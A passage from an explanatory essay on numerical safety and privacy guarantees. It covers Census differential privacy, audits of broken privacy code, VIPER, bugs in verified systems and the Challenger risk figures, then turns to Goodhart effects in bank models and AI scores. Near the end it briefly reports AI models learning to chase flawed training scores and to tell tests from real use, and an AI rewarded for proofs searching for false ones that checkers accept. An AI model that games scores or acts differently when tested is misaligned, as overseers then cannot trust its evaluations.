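All the feedback that the Census Bureau lists as a reason for the last increase concerned the quality of the statistics. Data users wanted better figures for tribal areas, small towns, race and ethnicity, and empty homes. The Bureau refused some requests, such as those for nearly perfect counts for every block. The 19.61 figure isn't the total for the whole census, because the Bureau later used more of what it calls its privacy-loss budget on a larger set of tables, published in 2023.

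By itself, a guarantee that lets the odds grow 330 million times rules out very little. The tables don't necessarily expose people, though, because the Bureau divided the total epsilon among many tables and levels of geography, and an attacker would have to combine a great many of them to get near the limit. The Bureau also reviewed the 2023 tables' protection both empirically and mathematically before approving them. With an epsilon this large, most of the confidence in the tables' protection has to come from empirical evidence.

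Readers could easily have credited the theorem instead. In a primer, the research institute Data & Society (2019) told data users that the new system "should be reassuring because it guarantees a defined measure of confidentiality". The Bureau did not settle on a value for epsilon until more than a year later, and the primer's statement would have been equally true whether that value was 1 or 100.

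Critics mostly objected to the guarantee's effects on the census data. Kenny et al. (2021) found that the noise could prevent mapmakers from drawing districts that met the courts' standards for equal population. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) supported the aim of stronger protection but found that the method had delayed data, made them less detailed and made some of them worse. The main file after the redistricting tables had 36 block-level tables, down from 73 in 2010, and came out in May 2023, nearly two years later in the cycle than the 2010 version. The panel also knew of no case in which anyone outside the Bureau had re-identified a person from the older, swapped tables.

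Republican officials in Alabama sued to block the method, but the case ended without stopping it, and states across the country drew their maps from the noisy data. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that America First Legal, a group co-founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued in 2025 to force the release of new 2020 results. A court ruled that the group had sued too late, and the group refiled the case against a different technique.

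The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June 2026, then banned the Census Bureau from adding random noise to any new statistical product. The Bureau may still make figures coarser, for instance by rounding or grouping them, and may withhold figures as a last resort. A department spokesperson said that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the statistics, but gave no examples when a reporter asked. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) adds that swapping records also counts as noise, and that tables already published will stay as they are.

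The ban rules out any differential privacy guarantee for new tables. Rounding involves no chance, so a given database always produces the same table. For some pair of databases D and D′ that differ in one record, that record tips a count over the rounding boundary. One table then has probability 1 under D and 0 under D′, so no finite epsilon satisfies the inequality. Rounded tables may still protect people well, but nobody can express that protection as an epsilon.

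They will also contain less information. John Abowd, who led the Bureau's switch to differential privacy as its chief scientist, expects most mapmakers to find redistricting data unusable if coarsening is the only protection. In September 2026 The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations that use or support census data, complained that the order had indefinitely delayed the newest results of the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly survey.

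Swapping had introduced errors for three decades without a comparable dispute, partly because it left the number of people in each area unchanged, which the new method generally did not. The Bureau had also never disclosed how much error swapping caused, whereas for 2020 it published test data at each stage and invited complaints. An agency that expects disclosure to provoke such a dispute has a reason to withhold its error figures.

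### What people think the guarantee covers

In *I need a better description*, Cummings and colleagues (2021) studied what users expect from differential privacy when they read the kinds of description they are likely to encounter. They found that it can address the leaks people worry about, but that organisations describe it so differently that users form haphazard and often inaccurate expectations. Those expectations, along with how much people already worry about privacy, affect whether they agree to share their data.

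This shows that two people can receive the same protection and make different decisions because it was described to them differently. It doesn't prove that people trust the guarantee too much, since an inaccurate expectation can also be too low. The term "differential privacy" also covers different arrangements. Apple's devices add noise before sending data to the company, while the Census Bureau collects everyone's true answers and adds noise only when it publishes. Someone who knows only that both used differential privacy could reasonably conclude that the Bureau never sees their real answers.

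Sellers of privacy software may promise more than the inequality supports. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that its product makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. The inequality only limits how much the odds can change, and any epsilon above zero allows some change.

One proposed remedy is a standard label, like a nutrition label. For *We Need a Standard* (2025), researchers asked experts in differential privacy what it should show. The experts agreed on epsilon, delta (which bounds the probability of a privacy failure in the worst case) and the related measures that some systems use in place of epsilon. One called epsilon "a Rosetta Stone" for comparing different kinds of differential privacy. That may be true for experts, but other people who see one product labelled 6 and another labelled 12 will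 probably think the second is half as private, when its limit on the change in a snoop's odds is 400 times looser. A label that gave this limit instead of epsilon would avoid the problem, though it would still have to specify whether the figure applied to one item, one day or a lifetime.

### Software that broke its own guarantee

A differential privacy guarantee can also fail because a program does not correctly implement the algorithm that was proven private. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited a new method for training neural networks on private data. The method's inventors had released software that learned to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.21 and a delta of 0.00001. It outperformed the best earlier methods by a factor of 30.

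A proof gives an upper limit on epsilon. An audit works from the other side and finds a lower limit by attacking the system. If the lower limit comes out above the upper one, the guarantee is false. Tramèr and colleagues proceeded as follows:

- They took one image of a digit, gave it the wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern to make it stand out.
- They trained 100,000 models on the standard set of 60,000 images, and another 100,000 on the same set plus the odd image.
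- They tested how well each model fitted the odd image. If the fit was better than a threshold they had chosen in advance, they guessed that the model had trained on it.

The guess was "yes" for 4,922 of the models that had trained on the image and for 174 of those that had not. At an epsilon of 0.21, the first rate should be at most about 1.23 times the second, so with 174 false alarms there should have been no more than about 216 correct "yes" guesses. After allowing for chance, Tramèr and colleagues put the true rate at no less than 4,491 per 100,000 for models that had trained on the image and no more than 274 per 100,000 for those that had not. The ratio of these bounds is about 16.4, and its natural logarithm gives an epsilon above 2.79, over 13 times the claimed value.

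The cause was a small coding error. The program trains on batches of 4,096 images and averages over each batch, which reduces the influence of any one image. The code accounted for this at one step and then again when it set the amount of noise, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. With the right amount, the model became much less accurate. The inventors accepted the finding and began fixing the code.

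The inventors were competent researchers, two of whom, Joseph Near and David Darais, went on to write NIST's guidance on evaluating differential privacy. Tramèr and colleagues knew of very similar mistakes in two earlier programs and describe errors in proofs and code as surprisingly common.

An audit can show that a guarantee is false but cannot show that it is true, because a better attack might succeed where the audit's attack failed. Tramèr and colleagues say that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim of 0.21 with 99% confidence. Training that many is practical for a digit recogniser but not for a model that takes months to train. Researchers have therefore developed audits that need a single training run, in which a guesser tries to tell which of many known examples the model trained on. *How Well Can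 Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines why these audits can underestimate the true epsilon, which means they can miss a fault. According to *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), auditors who see only a program's inputs and outputs also struggle with modern systems, which chain many components together. The paper proposes a tool that looks partly inside the program and that developers could run while writing it.

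### Why outsiders could find the faults

If the inventors had claimed only "strong privacy", the 4,922 correct guesses would not have contradicted them, and they could have replied that the attack was artificial and the privacy still strong. Because they had claimed 0.21, a measurement of 2.79 showed that the claim was false. This is the best evidence so far for the supporters' argument that a number makes it easier to hold people to their claims.

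The audit relied on published code as well as the published number. Tramèr and colleagues credit the inventors for releasing their code and say the audit would have been significantly more complicated without it. Apple had published neither code nor epsilon, so Tang and colleagues had to reverse-engineer its operating system. Even then, they could show only that the permitted privacy loss was far higher than researchers usually consider reasonable, not that Apple had broken a promise.

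Differential privacy makes openness easier than older methods did. As *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (2020) explains, an organisation can publish exactly how it adds noise without weakening the guarantee, and statisticians need that information to draw unbiased conclusions from the data. When the Census Bureau used swapping, an older method, it had to keep its procedure secret. For the 2020 census, it promised to release both its code and its epsilon. It still withheld a file of intermediate results that shows the error more directly. *Making Differential Privacy Work for Census Data Users* (2023) describes how researchers tried to get that file through an open letter, a freedom of information request and a lawsuit.

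Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and two colleagues proposed a public "Epsilon Registry" in *Differential Privacy in Practice* (Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan, 2019). Organisations would routinely disclose such choices there, recording how they had applied the method so that others could learn from them and judge them. For some years the closest equivalent was a blog by Ted, a privacy researcher. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* covers projects that publish their epsilon and say what it applies to, and puts those that merely mention differential privacy in a separate list at the end.

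OpenDP now hosts a register of differential privacy deployments. It covers the choice of epsilon, the unit of privacy (whether the limit protects one item, one person or something else) and the security of the underlying data. Apple's customers could have used these entries to see the difference between an epsilon of 2 per item and 16 per day. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, and NIST has published a draft report on it. Participation is voluntary, and organisations with an embarrassingly high epsilon have the least reason to take part.

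*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's guidance for people who have to judge somebody else's claim. NIST produced it in response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It arranges the factors an evaluator should consider in a pyramid and lists "privacy hazards", the common pitfalls in turning the mathematics into working systems. NIST decided that buyers needed guidance to interpret the number, even though differential privacy has a precise definition and a proof.

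### An easier case than AI safety

Differential privacy is close to an ideal case for a quantified guarantee. The property is narrow, since it concerns only how a program's output depends on its input. It also needs no world model. The program generates the randomness itself, so its designers know the distribution of the noise, whereas the designer of a drone controller has to guess at the wind. *A Statistical Overview on Data Privacy* (2020) points out that the guarantee also makes no assumptions about what an intruder already knows.

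This removes the largest source of doubt about the overall risk. The remaining risk is mostly from a coding error, a badly chosen privacy unit or a leak of the raw data, all of which engineers can look for. A bound on the harm an AI system does in the world could fail because of the same mistakes, and also because of hazards that nobody included in the model.

A numerical safety claim about an AI system would also be harder to check by experiment. Tramèr and colleagues could stage the same privacy failure thousands of times without risk to anyone. If a developer claimed that an AI system causes serious harm at most once in a million uses, and the true rate were ten times higher, testers would need about 300,000 realistic trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A single failure wouldn't refute the claim, because a system that met it would still have about a 26% chance of failing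 at least once in that many trials.

Some AI guarantees would be closer to differential privacy. If a proof covers only what a machine outputs, such as a proof that a DNA synthesiser makes nothing outside an approved list, an auditor can order forbidden sequences and see whether the machine makes any.

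## What went wrong when proofs and safety figures were relied on

The digit recogniser that broke its privacy guarantee had a mistake in its code, though the theorem behind it was sound. The problem with VIPER, a British microprocessor of the late 1980s, was that the proof used to help sell it was unfinished. Nobody had found a fault in the chips themselves when the dispute over them reached the lawyers.

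### VIPER and the missing links in its proof

Three researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed the VIPER microprocessor for uses in which a computer failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls. A microprocessor has too many possible states to test them all, so they set out to prove that the design met its specification. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, recounts that *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip" and *The Engineer* reported that it had a mathematical proof that it was free from design faults.

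The team planned a chain of proofs between four descriptions of the chip. The top-level specification states what each instruction does. The "major-state machine" breaks each instruction into steps, the "block model" describes the main components, and the gate-level design is detailed enough to manufacture from. Brock and Hunt's *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991) reviewed the chain for NASA.

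| Link | Best evidence for it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Specification to major-state machine | Machine-checked proof of over a million steps | Complete |
| Specification to block model | Machine-checked proof of over seven million steps | Unfinished |
| Block model to gate-level design | Simulation with over 6,000 test patterns | No proof that the patterns cover every case |

Even the complete proof left some of VIPER's behaviour unverified. Avra Cohn, who constructed both machine-checked proofs at the University of Cambridge, explains in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that the two descriptions in the finished proof used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not cover whether VIPER could add. The specification also left out what the chip does when its memory fails to respond, although stopping in that situation was one of the chip's safety features.

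The descriptions contained mistakes too. The project's leader, John Cullyer, had worked through the first link by hand and concluded that it held. Cohn redid the proof by computer and found that the major-state machine, as described, checked whether the previous instruction was legal instead of the one it had just fetched. Fortunately, the real chips did not have this error, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents, but this also meant that the proof was only loosely connected to the product. Cohn later swapped two line names when translating a diagram into logic, derived plausible results from the wrong description, and found the mistake only through an unsystematic inspection.

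Charter Technologies, a small English company that had licensed VIPER technology, sued the Ministry of Defence in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested the case, and Charter went into liquidation before a court could hear it, so no judge ruled on what counts as a mathematical proof.

It is hard to say how far the claim misled Charter or anyone else. VIPER was slow and unfamiliar, which gave customers other reasons to avoid it. Charter had also helped to spread the claim. Brock and Hunt quote a 1988 advertisement by Digby Dyke, whom MacKenzie identifies as Charter's managing director, that promised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification. The laboratory's own technical account had opened with a similar claim but then made clear that part of the proof was unfinished. The press reports that MacKenzie quotes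 repeated the claim without that qualification, as critics of quantified guarantees would predict.

The laboratory had a partial defence, because MacKenzie notes that most of mathematics has never had a fully formal proof either, so Brock and Hunt's standard was unusually strict. Their company was also developing a verified processor. But Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of their draft, and the gaps were substantive. The simulations covered the arithmetic unit only as eight separate slices, and the team relied on ordinary engineering arguments to conclude that the slices worked together.

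### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

Systems with finished proofs can also have serious faults. Over more than eight months, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found 16 bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Each system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, and the copies must stay consistent even if messages go missing or a machine crashes.

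| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to networks and disks | 11 | A server erased its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specifications and stated checks | 2 | A specification allowed a server to carry out a repeated request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool approved any program if the proving software crashed |
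| Proved protocols (the rules for keeping copies consistent) | 0 | |

The count of zero bugs in the proved code depends slightly on how one counts. In one of the 11 bugs, a function that a tool had generated from proved code ran out of memory and crashed when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered what the function computed but not how much memory it used. Fonseca and colleagues reasonably attribute the bug to the surrounding software, but that distinction might not matter to a customer whose servers had all stopped.

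Researchers demonstrated a gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program to switch off its protection against repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included that protection, and added a comment to the code to say so. Both sides reasoned correctly but used the term "linearizability" for different guarantees, and a buyer could easily have assumed the stronger one.

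The tool bug is more worrying for anyone who relies on a developer's honesty, because a developer could have announced a proof in good faith when none existed. IronFleet's package included incompatible software libraries that crashed the proving program, and the build tool then reported success, even for a program that asserted something false.

All three systems had at least one bug outside the proved protocols. They were research prototypes, and three is a small sample, so this does not give a failure rate for proofs in general. But it suggests that a regulator should want evidence before putting the chance of a faulty assumption as low as 1%, the figure in the earlier example of how a proved bound relates to overall risk.

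### New faults, found with AI

More software is now in this position because proofs have become cheaper. In February 2026 the auditing company Symbolic Software reported faults in libcrux, a library of encryption code. The company's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) quotes marketing that said the library offered "the highest level of assurance". A week later Bhargavan, one of libcrux's developers, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). Bhargavan acknowledged bugs in unverified parts, including one of Bhargavan's own, but wrote that nobody had yet found any in the verified code.

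By June the auditor's list had grown to 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, which Kobeissi (2026) describes in *Verification Theatre*. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. The other four were in verified specifications and proof code, including a wrong constant, a false proof and a wrong definition of multiplication that undermined further proofs. A program can be correct even if its specification is wrong, so Kobeissi and Bhargavan may disagree less than it appears. But a proof that code matches a wrong specification gives users no reason to trust the code.

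The proofs also apply to a translation of the code, not the code itself. Kobeissi (2026) reports in *Verification Facade* that the translation tool can distort what the original program does. After the first dispute, the developer began rewriting its documentation to state more precisely what it had verified.

Proof checkers can have faults too. Lean is a program that checks proofs in mathematics and software, and it relies on a small core called the kernel. On 22 July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a kernel fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Six days later they fixed a more serious one that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept any theorem, true or false (Lean, 2026). Ramana Kumar had exposed that fault by publishing an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. According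 to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they released a fix within an hour of the formal report.

Checking a proof with a second, independent program is a sensible precaution, but it can fail. One such program, nanoda, did not share the second fault but had a different one, and Kumar demonstrated that a single false proof could exploit both faults. If each checker had an independent 1% chance of accepting a false proof, only one false proof in 10,000 would get past both. That calculation fails when an attacker, or an AI system rewarded for producing proofs, searches for a false proof that both would accept.

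In September the security company Trail of Bits found another way to get Lean to accept a false proof while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean has two ways of computing the result when a program asks for a piece of text from an extremely distant position. Lean's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Combining these results "proves" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

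The kernel was not at fault this time. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included the extra assumption that the compiler was correct. An expert who read the list would have been warned, but someone who looked only at the tick on the screen would have seen an accepted proof.

When AI agents write the specification as well as the program, mistakes in the specification become the main worry. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote and proved. One specification did not match the published standard, and the mismatch caused a defect in an encryption program. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that reviewers of AI-built proof checkers found defects that the agents' own tests had missed. In one case, two trusted components read the same text differently, which let a spurious proof through.

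AI can help review specifications. *Vero* (2026), a test of how well AI agents build verified software, used AI systems to look for specifications that were false or impossible to satisfy. They found 38 defects in nine of the test's 43 projects, and people confirmed them. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 and OpenAI's Codex found 30, with 25 in common. Claude found 25 of Codex's 30, which would suggest that it catches about 83% of defects if the two searched independently. The total would then be about 40 (33/0.83), and both would have missed only one or two. But AI systems may well overlook the same defects, in which case more remain.

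### What the proofs prevented

Fonseca and colleagues also examined a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. They counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in every system, whereas months of searching had found none in the proved protocols. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unproved systems were mature products with far more features and users. The difference in protocol bugs is still good evidence that proofs prevent bugs in the parts of a system they cover.

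The study is weaker evidence that proof makes a whole product safe. The 12 protocol bugs were about 2% of the 555 in the sample. Another 390 were in data storage and management tools, which none of the three proofs covered. Protocol bugs may be unusually harmful and so could account for more than 2% of the damage, but the study does not measure that.

Ten AI agents built and verified a version of zlib, a standard program for compressing files. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author removed the proofs, so that Claude would not know about them, and had Claude attack the program. Claude ran it more than 105 million times on deliberately awkward inputs and found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find a memory fault in the underlying Lean software, and a separate flaw in an unverified part that reads archive files, which let a 156-byte file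 crash the program.

One of the main theorems shows why both results are possible. It proves that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. An attacker's file may not have come from the compressor, so this theorem alone guarantees nothing about it.

Longer experience with HACL*, a verified encryption library that Firefox and Linux use, shows the same pattern. Bhargavan, who helped build it, reports that in nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified connecting code, which is 1,800 lines alongside 135,000 lines generated from verified code. This is a developer's account of their own project, but it matches what others found in CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a machine). Fonseca and colleagues cite an earlier study that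 found 11 bugs in CompCert. According to the account of the zlib test, that study found none in the compiler's verified optimisation stages.

Proof can also uncover faults that other methods miss. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formal verification of a blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked. The company was describing its own work, and a different AI system might have caught the bugs. But any search for bugs can stop too early, and a completed proof of the right property avoids that problem.

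### Challenger and the figure of 1 in 100,000

None of these proofs came with a probability of disaster, but NASA's managers had one for the space shuttle. Shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of Challenger's two booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident and wrote *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986) as an appendix to its report.

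Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was a confident opinion rather than a calculation of the shuttle's overall risk. According to a 1985 NASA document that Feynman quotes, the shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. In the same document, NASA contrasted uncrewed programmes, which used numerical probabilities, with crewed ones, which relied on engineering judgement.

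Better evidence was available from earlier rocket flights. A range safety officer, whose job was to protect the public from rockets that went wrong, had studied nearly 2,900 flights and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two boosters, which roughly doubled the risk of a booster failure.

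The engineers also disagreed with one another. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated a failure rate of 1 in 300 for the shuttle's main engines, while the manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000. But a reader could compare these figures with each other and with the record of engine tests, and ask why they differed by a factor of more than 30.

People cite Challenger as an example both of misleading risk figures and of failing to calculate risk, and both descriptions are partly right. NASA had avoided a proper risk calculation for the shuttle as a whole but produced numbers that looked like the result of one. In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), Feynman describes a NASA report that gave a probability for nearly every engine part, including 1 in 10 million that a certain pipe would burst. Nobody could have known such a figure, and he concluded that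 someone had chosen the values to add up to 1 in 100,000.

Another number misled people about the joint itself. On an earlier flight, hot gas had burned a third of the way into a rubber seal. Managers said this left a "safety factor of three", because the seal would fail only if the damage went three times as deep. In engineering, a safety factor describes how much more than the expected load a part can bear without damage. The seal was not supposed to burn at all, so the damage was a sign that nobody understood the joint.

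There is less evidence that the 1 in 100,000 figure led to the launch. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. The dispute was about the seals and the temperature, not the overall figure. The figure may have mattered more to the politicians who funded the shuttle and the people who agreed to fly on it.

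The shuttle flew 135 times in all, with a second loss in 2003. That is one loss in about 68 flights, close to the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been less than one in a million.

### The proof, the number or the description

The main problem with VIPER was how its proof was described. A table of finished and unfinished links in the proof, printed beside every claim of proof, would have corrected the impression that the proof was complete, without changing the mathematics. A similar table would have helped a buyer who misread IronFleet's guarantee about repeated requests.

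Better descriptions would not have been enough for many of the other software faults. IronFleet's developers could not have warned anyone about a tool that approved incorrect programs, because they did not know about it. Kobeissi's examples and the Lean faults also show that proofs and their checkers are sometimes wrong. More often, though, the faults arose where a proof relied on a specification, a tool or ordinary software, and people found them by testing and review. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for only those places and detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found, without testing the proved code.

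Before the Challenger accident, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, a figure with no sound basis. A requirement to show how they had calculated it would have exposed the problem. A ban on numbers would have left them free to say that the shuttle was extremely safe, and Feynman would have had no specific figure to compare with the record of 2,900 rocket flights. Regulators would rarely have a comparable record for checking a bound on the risk from an advanced AI system, so they would depend much more on seeing how the bound was calculated.

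## Whether developers optimise for the number instead of for safety

A regulator may see exactly how a developer calculated a bound but never see the calculations the developer tried first and dropped. If approval depends on the bound, the developer has a reason to keep whichever calculation gives the lowest figure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people gain from scoring well on it.

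In 1975, Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, warned that statistical regularities tend to collapse when officials use them for control. He was discussing monetary policy, where central banks had relied on a stable relation between the amount of money in an economy and variables such as income and interest rates. The best-known wording of his warning, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

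Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and some measures are less prone to it than others. A measure is more likely to stay reliable when developers optimise for it if the only easy way to improve the score is to improve the thing it measures.

### Lowering the bound without faking the proof

A developer has little to gain from forging a proof, because a proof-checking program will usually reject a false one, although checkers are occasionally faulty. The developer can more easily change what it decides before the proof begins.

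One such decision is which specification to use. A DNA synthesis company could try to prove that its system refuses every sequence useful for making a toxin, or only that it refuses sequences from a list of known toxins. The second claim is easier to prove and will usually come with a smaller upper bound on the probability of failure.

The world model gives developers more room to lower the number, because small changes to the model can change the calculated risk a lot. Suppose a drone crashes whenever the wind blows more than 25 metres per second above its average, and wind speeds follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 5 metres per second, the chance of such a gust at any moment is about one in 3.5 million, but with a standard deviation of 6 it is about one in 65,000. Two weather stations near the same airfield could easily give these two values, and a developer who uses data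 from the calmer one gets a risk 54 times lower.

A developer can also shorten the period that the bound covers. A one-in-a-million chance of failure per hour looks as good as one in a million per year, but a system running all year at the hourly rate would have about a 0.9% chance of failing during that year.

All these proofs would be correct, and the developer could state every assumption openly.

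### Ten honest models and a 35-fold error

A developer can report a bound that is far too low without ever preferring a weak model to a strong one. Suppose the true probability that an AI system causes serious harm is one in 10,000 a year. The developer builds ten equally defensible world models, proves a bound in each, and reports the lowest. The bounds' errors are independent, and the error in each bound's base-10 logarithm follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so each bound is as likely to be too high as too low and is typically off by a factor of ten.

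The expected error is then the expected value of the largest of ten independent draws from a standard bell curve. If φ(x) is the height of the curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that one draw falls below x, this value is

∫ x · 10 · φ(x) · Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54.

Φ(x)⁹ is the chance that the other nine draws are all lower, and the 10 is there because any of the ten could be the largest. On this scale, 1.54 standard deviations is a factor of 10^1.54, or about 35, so the developer will typically report a risk of about one in 350,000.

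Suppose a regulator approves any system with a risk bound below one in 100,000. If a system's actual risk is ten times that limit, its chance of approval depends heavily on how many models the developer tries.

| Models tried | Typical understatement of the risk | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None on average | 16% |
| 3 | 7-fold | 40% |
| 10 | 35-fold | 82% |
| 100 | 320-fold | Over 99.99% |

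Nobody in this example has lied. The developer can defend the chosen model against any critic, because it is as good as the other nine. In practice the selection may be even less deliberate. A team goes back over its model only when the bound is disappointing, finds some excessive caution and tries again. Trying a hundred models is becoming practical now that AI can write proofs cheaply.

The example exaggerates the effect of selection if the models share errors, as they probably would if one team built them all from the same data. If shared errors account for half the variance, the models differ less, and picking the lowest bound typically understates the risk about 12-fold. The shared errors remain, though, and comparing the ten models wouldn't reveal them.

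### German banks and their own risk estimates

Banks have faced a similar incentive for years. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, to absorb losses. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany adopted in 2007, a bank could get permission to use its own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default within a year. A formula turned that probability into a capital requirement. On the formula's standard assumptions, a €1m loan to a large company required about €92,000 of capital if the bank estimated the probability at 2%, and about €74,000 at 1%. Capital is expensive, so a bank gained from the lower estimate.

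Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used records of individual German loans to see how banks responded to model-based regulation. The banks moved their loans to the new approach gradually, so the researchers could compare loans that had moved with loans still under the traditional approach, where the capital requirement did not depend on the bank's own estimate.

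An earlier version of the paper, also called *The limits of model-based regulation*, reports that the banks' estimates were systematically 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. Borrowers whom a bank rated at 1%, for example, would default at 1.5% to 2%. Loans granted under the new approach had higher default and loss rates than the others, although the rules treated them as less risky. Their interest rates were also higher, which suggests that the banks knew these borrowers were riskier than the regulator's figures implied.

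Honest mistakes may explain part of the gap. The financial crisis came soon after the change, and a model built on data from good years would not have predicted it. But a crisis should make a bank's estimates less accurate for all its loans, and *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a related study using the German credit register, found no such error for loans under the traditional approach. Behn and colleagues also found that banks with more to gain underreported risk more, which is hard to explain as a forecasting mistake.

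The comparison with proven bounds is imperfect because the banks' figures were statistical estimates. A proof would have ruled out errors in the calculation, but not a favourable choice of data or model. Researchers could measure the gap in banking because large numbers of borrowers repay or default every year. AI disasters should be too rare for this, which makes AI the harder case for a regulator.

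### Leaderboards and alignment scores

AI developers already use scores to choose among versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. Developers could keep the weaker results private. An experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation reached second place in April 2025, but the publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

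Votes on a website measure how much people like a model's answers, which has little to do with safety. There is less public evidence about safety scores, and most of it concerns what models learn in training, not what companies choose to report. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in training environments, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Anthropic uses thousands of these environments, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A flaw in an environment's scoring can teach a model to chase the score, and some recently reported misbehaviour was related to faulty environments.

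The same article gives results from Anthropic's automated audits of misaligned behaviour, in which a lower score is better. Four models that shared the same later stages of training scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67. The most capable of them, Claude Fable 5.2, did best. But it also gave the most indication that it could tell a test from real use, and a model that behaves well only in tests would get a good score without being safe. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, accepts that the evidence is preliminary.

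This suggests that a safety score can improve for the wrong reason even if everyone at the company wants a safe model. It isn't evidence that a developer has deliberately gamed a score.

### A capability limit measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed putting much more weight on a single measure, perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put it forward eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and suggests perplexity as the measure. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

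Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a log-perplexity of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Better predictions lower both figures. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss" when they measure it before reinforcement learning.

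Perplexity measures a model's capability. It is not a proven property, and a good score doesn't mean the model is safe. But the proposal raises the same question about incentives, because developers would have to meet a limit on a number they can influence. The limits would hold back the most capable models, so a developer would want its model's perplexity to look high.

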